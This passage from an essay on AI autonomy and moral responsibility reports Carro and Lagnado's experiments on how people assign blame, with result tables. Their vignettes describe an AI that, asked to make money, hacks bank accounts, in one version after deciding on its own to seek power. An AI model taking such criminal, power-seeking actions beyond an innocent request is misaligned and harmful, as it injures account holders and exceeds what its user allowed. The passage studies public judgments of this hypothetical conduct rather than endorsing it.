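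Some levels of autonomy also require abilities that designers can't simply assign. *Agents of Chaos* agrees with Feng and colleagues that autonomy should be a deliberate design decision. It also describes Mirsky's scale, on which a level-two agent can complete well-defined sub-tasks and a level-three agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. Instructing an agent to ask when unsure does little if the agent can't tell when it should be unsure.

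### How people assign blame

Even if philosophers and engineers agreed about a machine's autonomy, the public might judge it differently. Carro and Lagnado studied people's judgments in five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. In the basic story, a user asks an AI to make money and the AI does it by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for how far it caused the harm, how much blame it deserved, and how far it could have foreseen the result. On average, the 50 people in the first experiment rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45.

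The second experiment, with about 160 people, used the three levels of self-directedness described earlier. Each participant read one version of the story:

| Who chose what | Blame for AI | Blame for user | AI as cause | User as cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 47 | 87 | 62 | 82 |
| User chose goal, AI chose means | 74 | 50 | 80 | 51 |
| AI chose goal and means | 73 | 49 | 78 | 48 |

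Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the means itself, and Carro and Lagnado suggest that this is an effect of autonomy. But the user's request also changes between the first two stories, from ordering a crime to asking for something innocent, so she would deserve less blame in the second even if the AI's autonomy made no difference. The last two stories are a better test, because the user is innocent in both and the AI is much more self-directed in the last, where it decides to seek power and then looks for money to achieve it. The average ratings for these two stories are almost the same, and the difference in how far people considered the AI a cause was not statistically significant. Perhaps participants cared whether the AI chose to commit the crime and not where its larger goal came from.

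The third experiment reversed the roles: an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. When the person chose the means, participants gave him about 94 points for blame, compared with 74 for an AI that had done the same. When the AI ordered the hacking and the person only carried it out, he still got about 87 points, the same as a user who had ordered an AI to do it. Participants apparently expected a person, more than an AI, to refuse an order to commit a crime.

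In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added to the story the company that developed the AI. The company had either ignored its own safety tests or failed to carry them out. Participants considered it an important cause of the harm. They lowered their ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. This is some evidence against the fear that people who blame a machine will excuse its makers, at least when the story mentions what the makers did wrong.

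The fifth experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the story where the user makes an innocent request, her blame fell from 50 points to 28, although she had done the same thing as before. Participants gave 70 points to the language model and 79 to the tool. Describing a machine as two parts does not make its user less guilty, so at least one of her two ratings must differ from the blame she deserves.

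Other experiments show how much people's judgements depend on the setting. Carro and Lagnado report that a 2025 study by Qiao and colleagues found similar levels of blame for humans and AI in healthcare, while other researchers found that people blame self-driving vehicles more than the humans involved. They also cite a 2024 study by Joo, in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. Giving a delivery agent a name and a friendly voice might therefore lead customers to blame the agent more and the company less, without making the agent better at recognising a moral reason.

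People may also mean different things when they blame a machine. A driver can blame her brakes for a crash without thinking that they did anything wrong, and a participant who gives an AI a high blame score on a scale from 0 to 100 may mean no more than that. List cites public opinion research suggesting that most people doubt AI systems have free will. If so, some people who give an AI 74 points for blame may not think it deserves blame in the way a person would.

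These experiments help predict how jurors or customers will react, and Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causes often rely on common sense. But participants had to accept the stories' claims about the AI, including that it had made its own decision. Whether a real agent deserves blame depends on whether it could recognise that the theft was wrong and act on that recognition, and the participants had no evidence about either.
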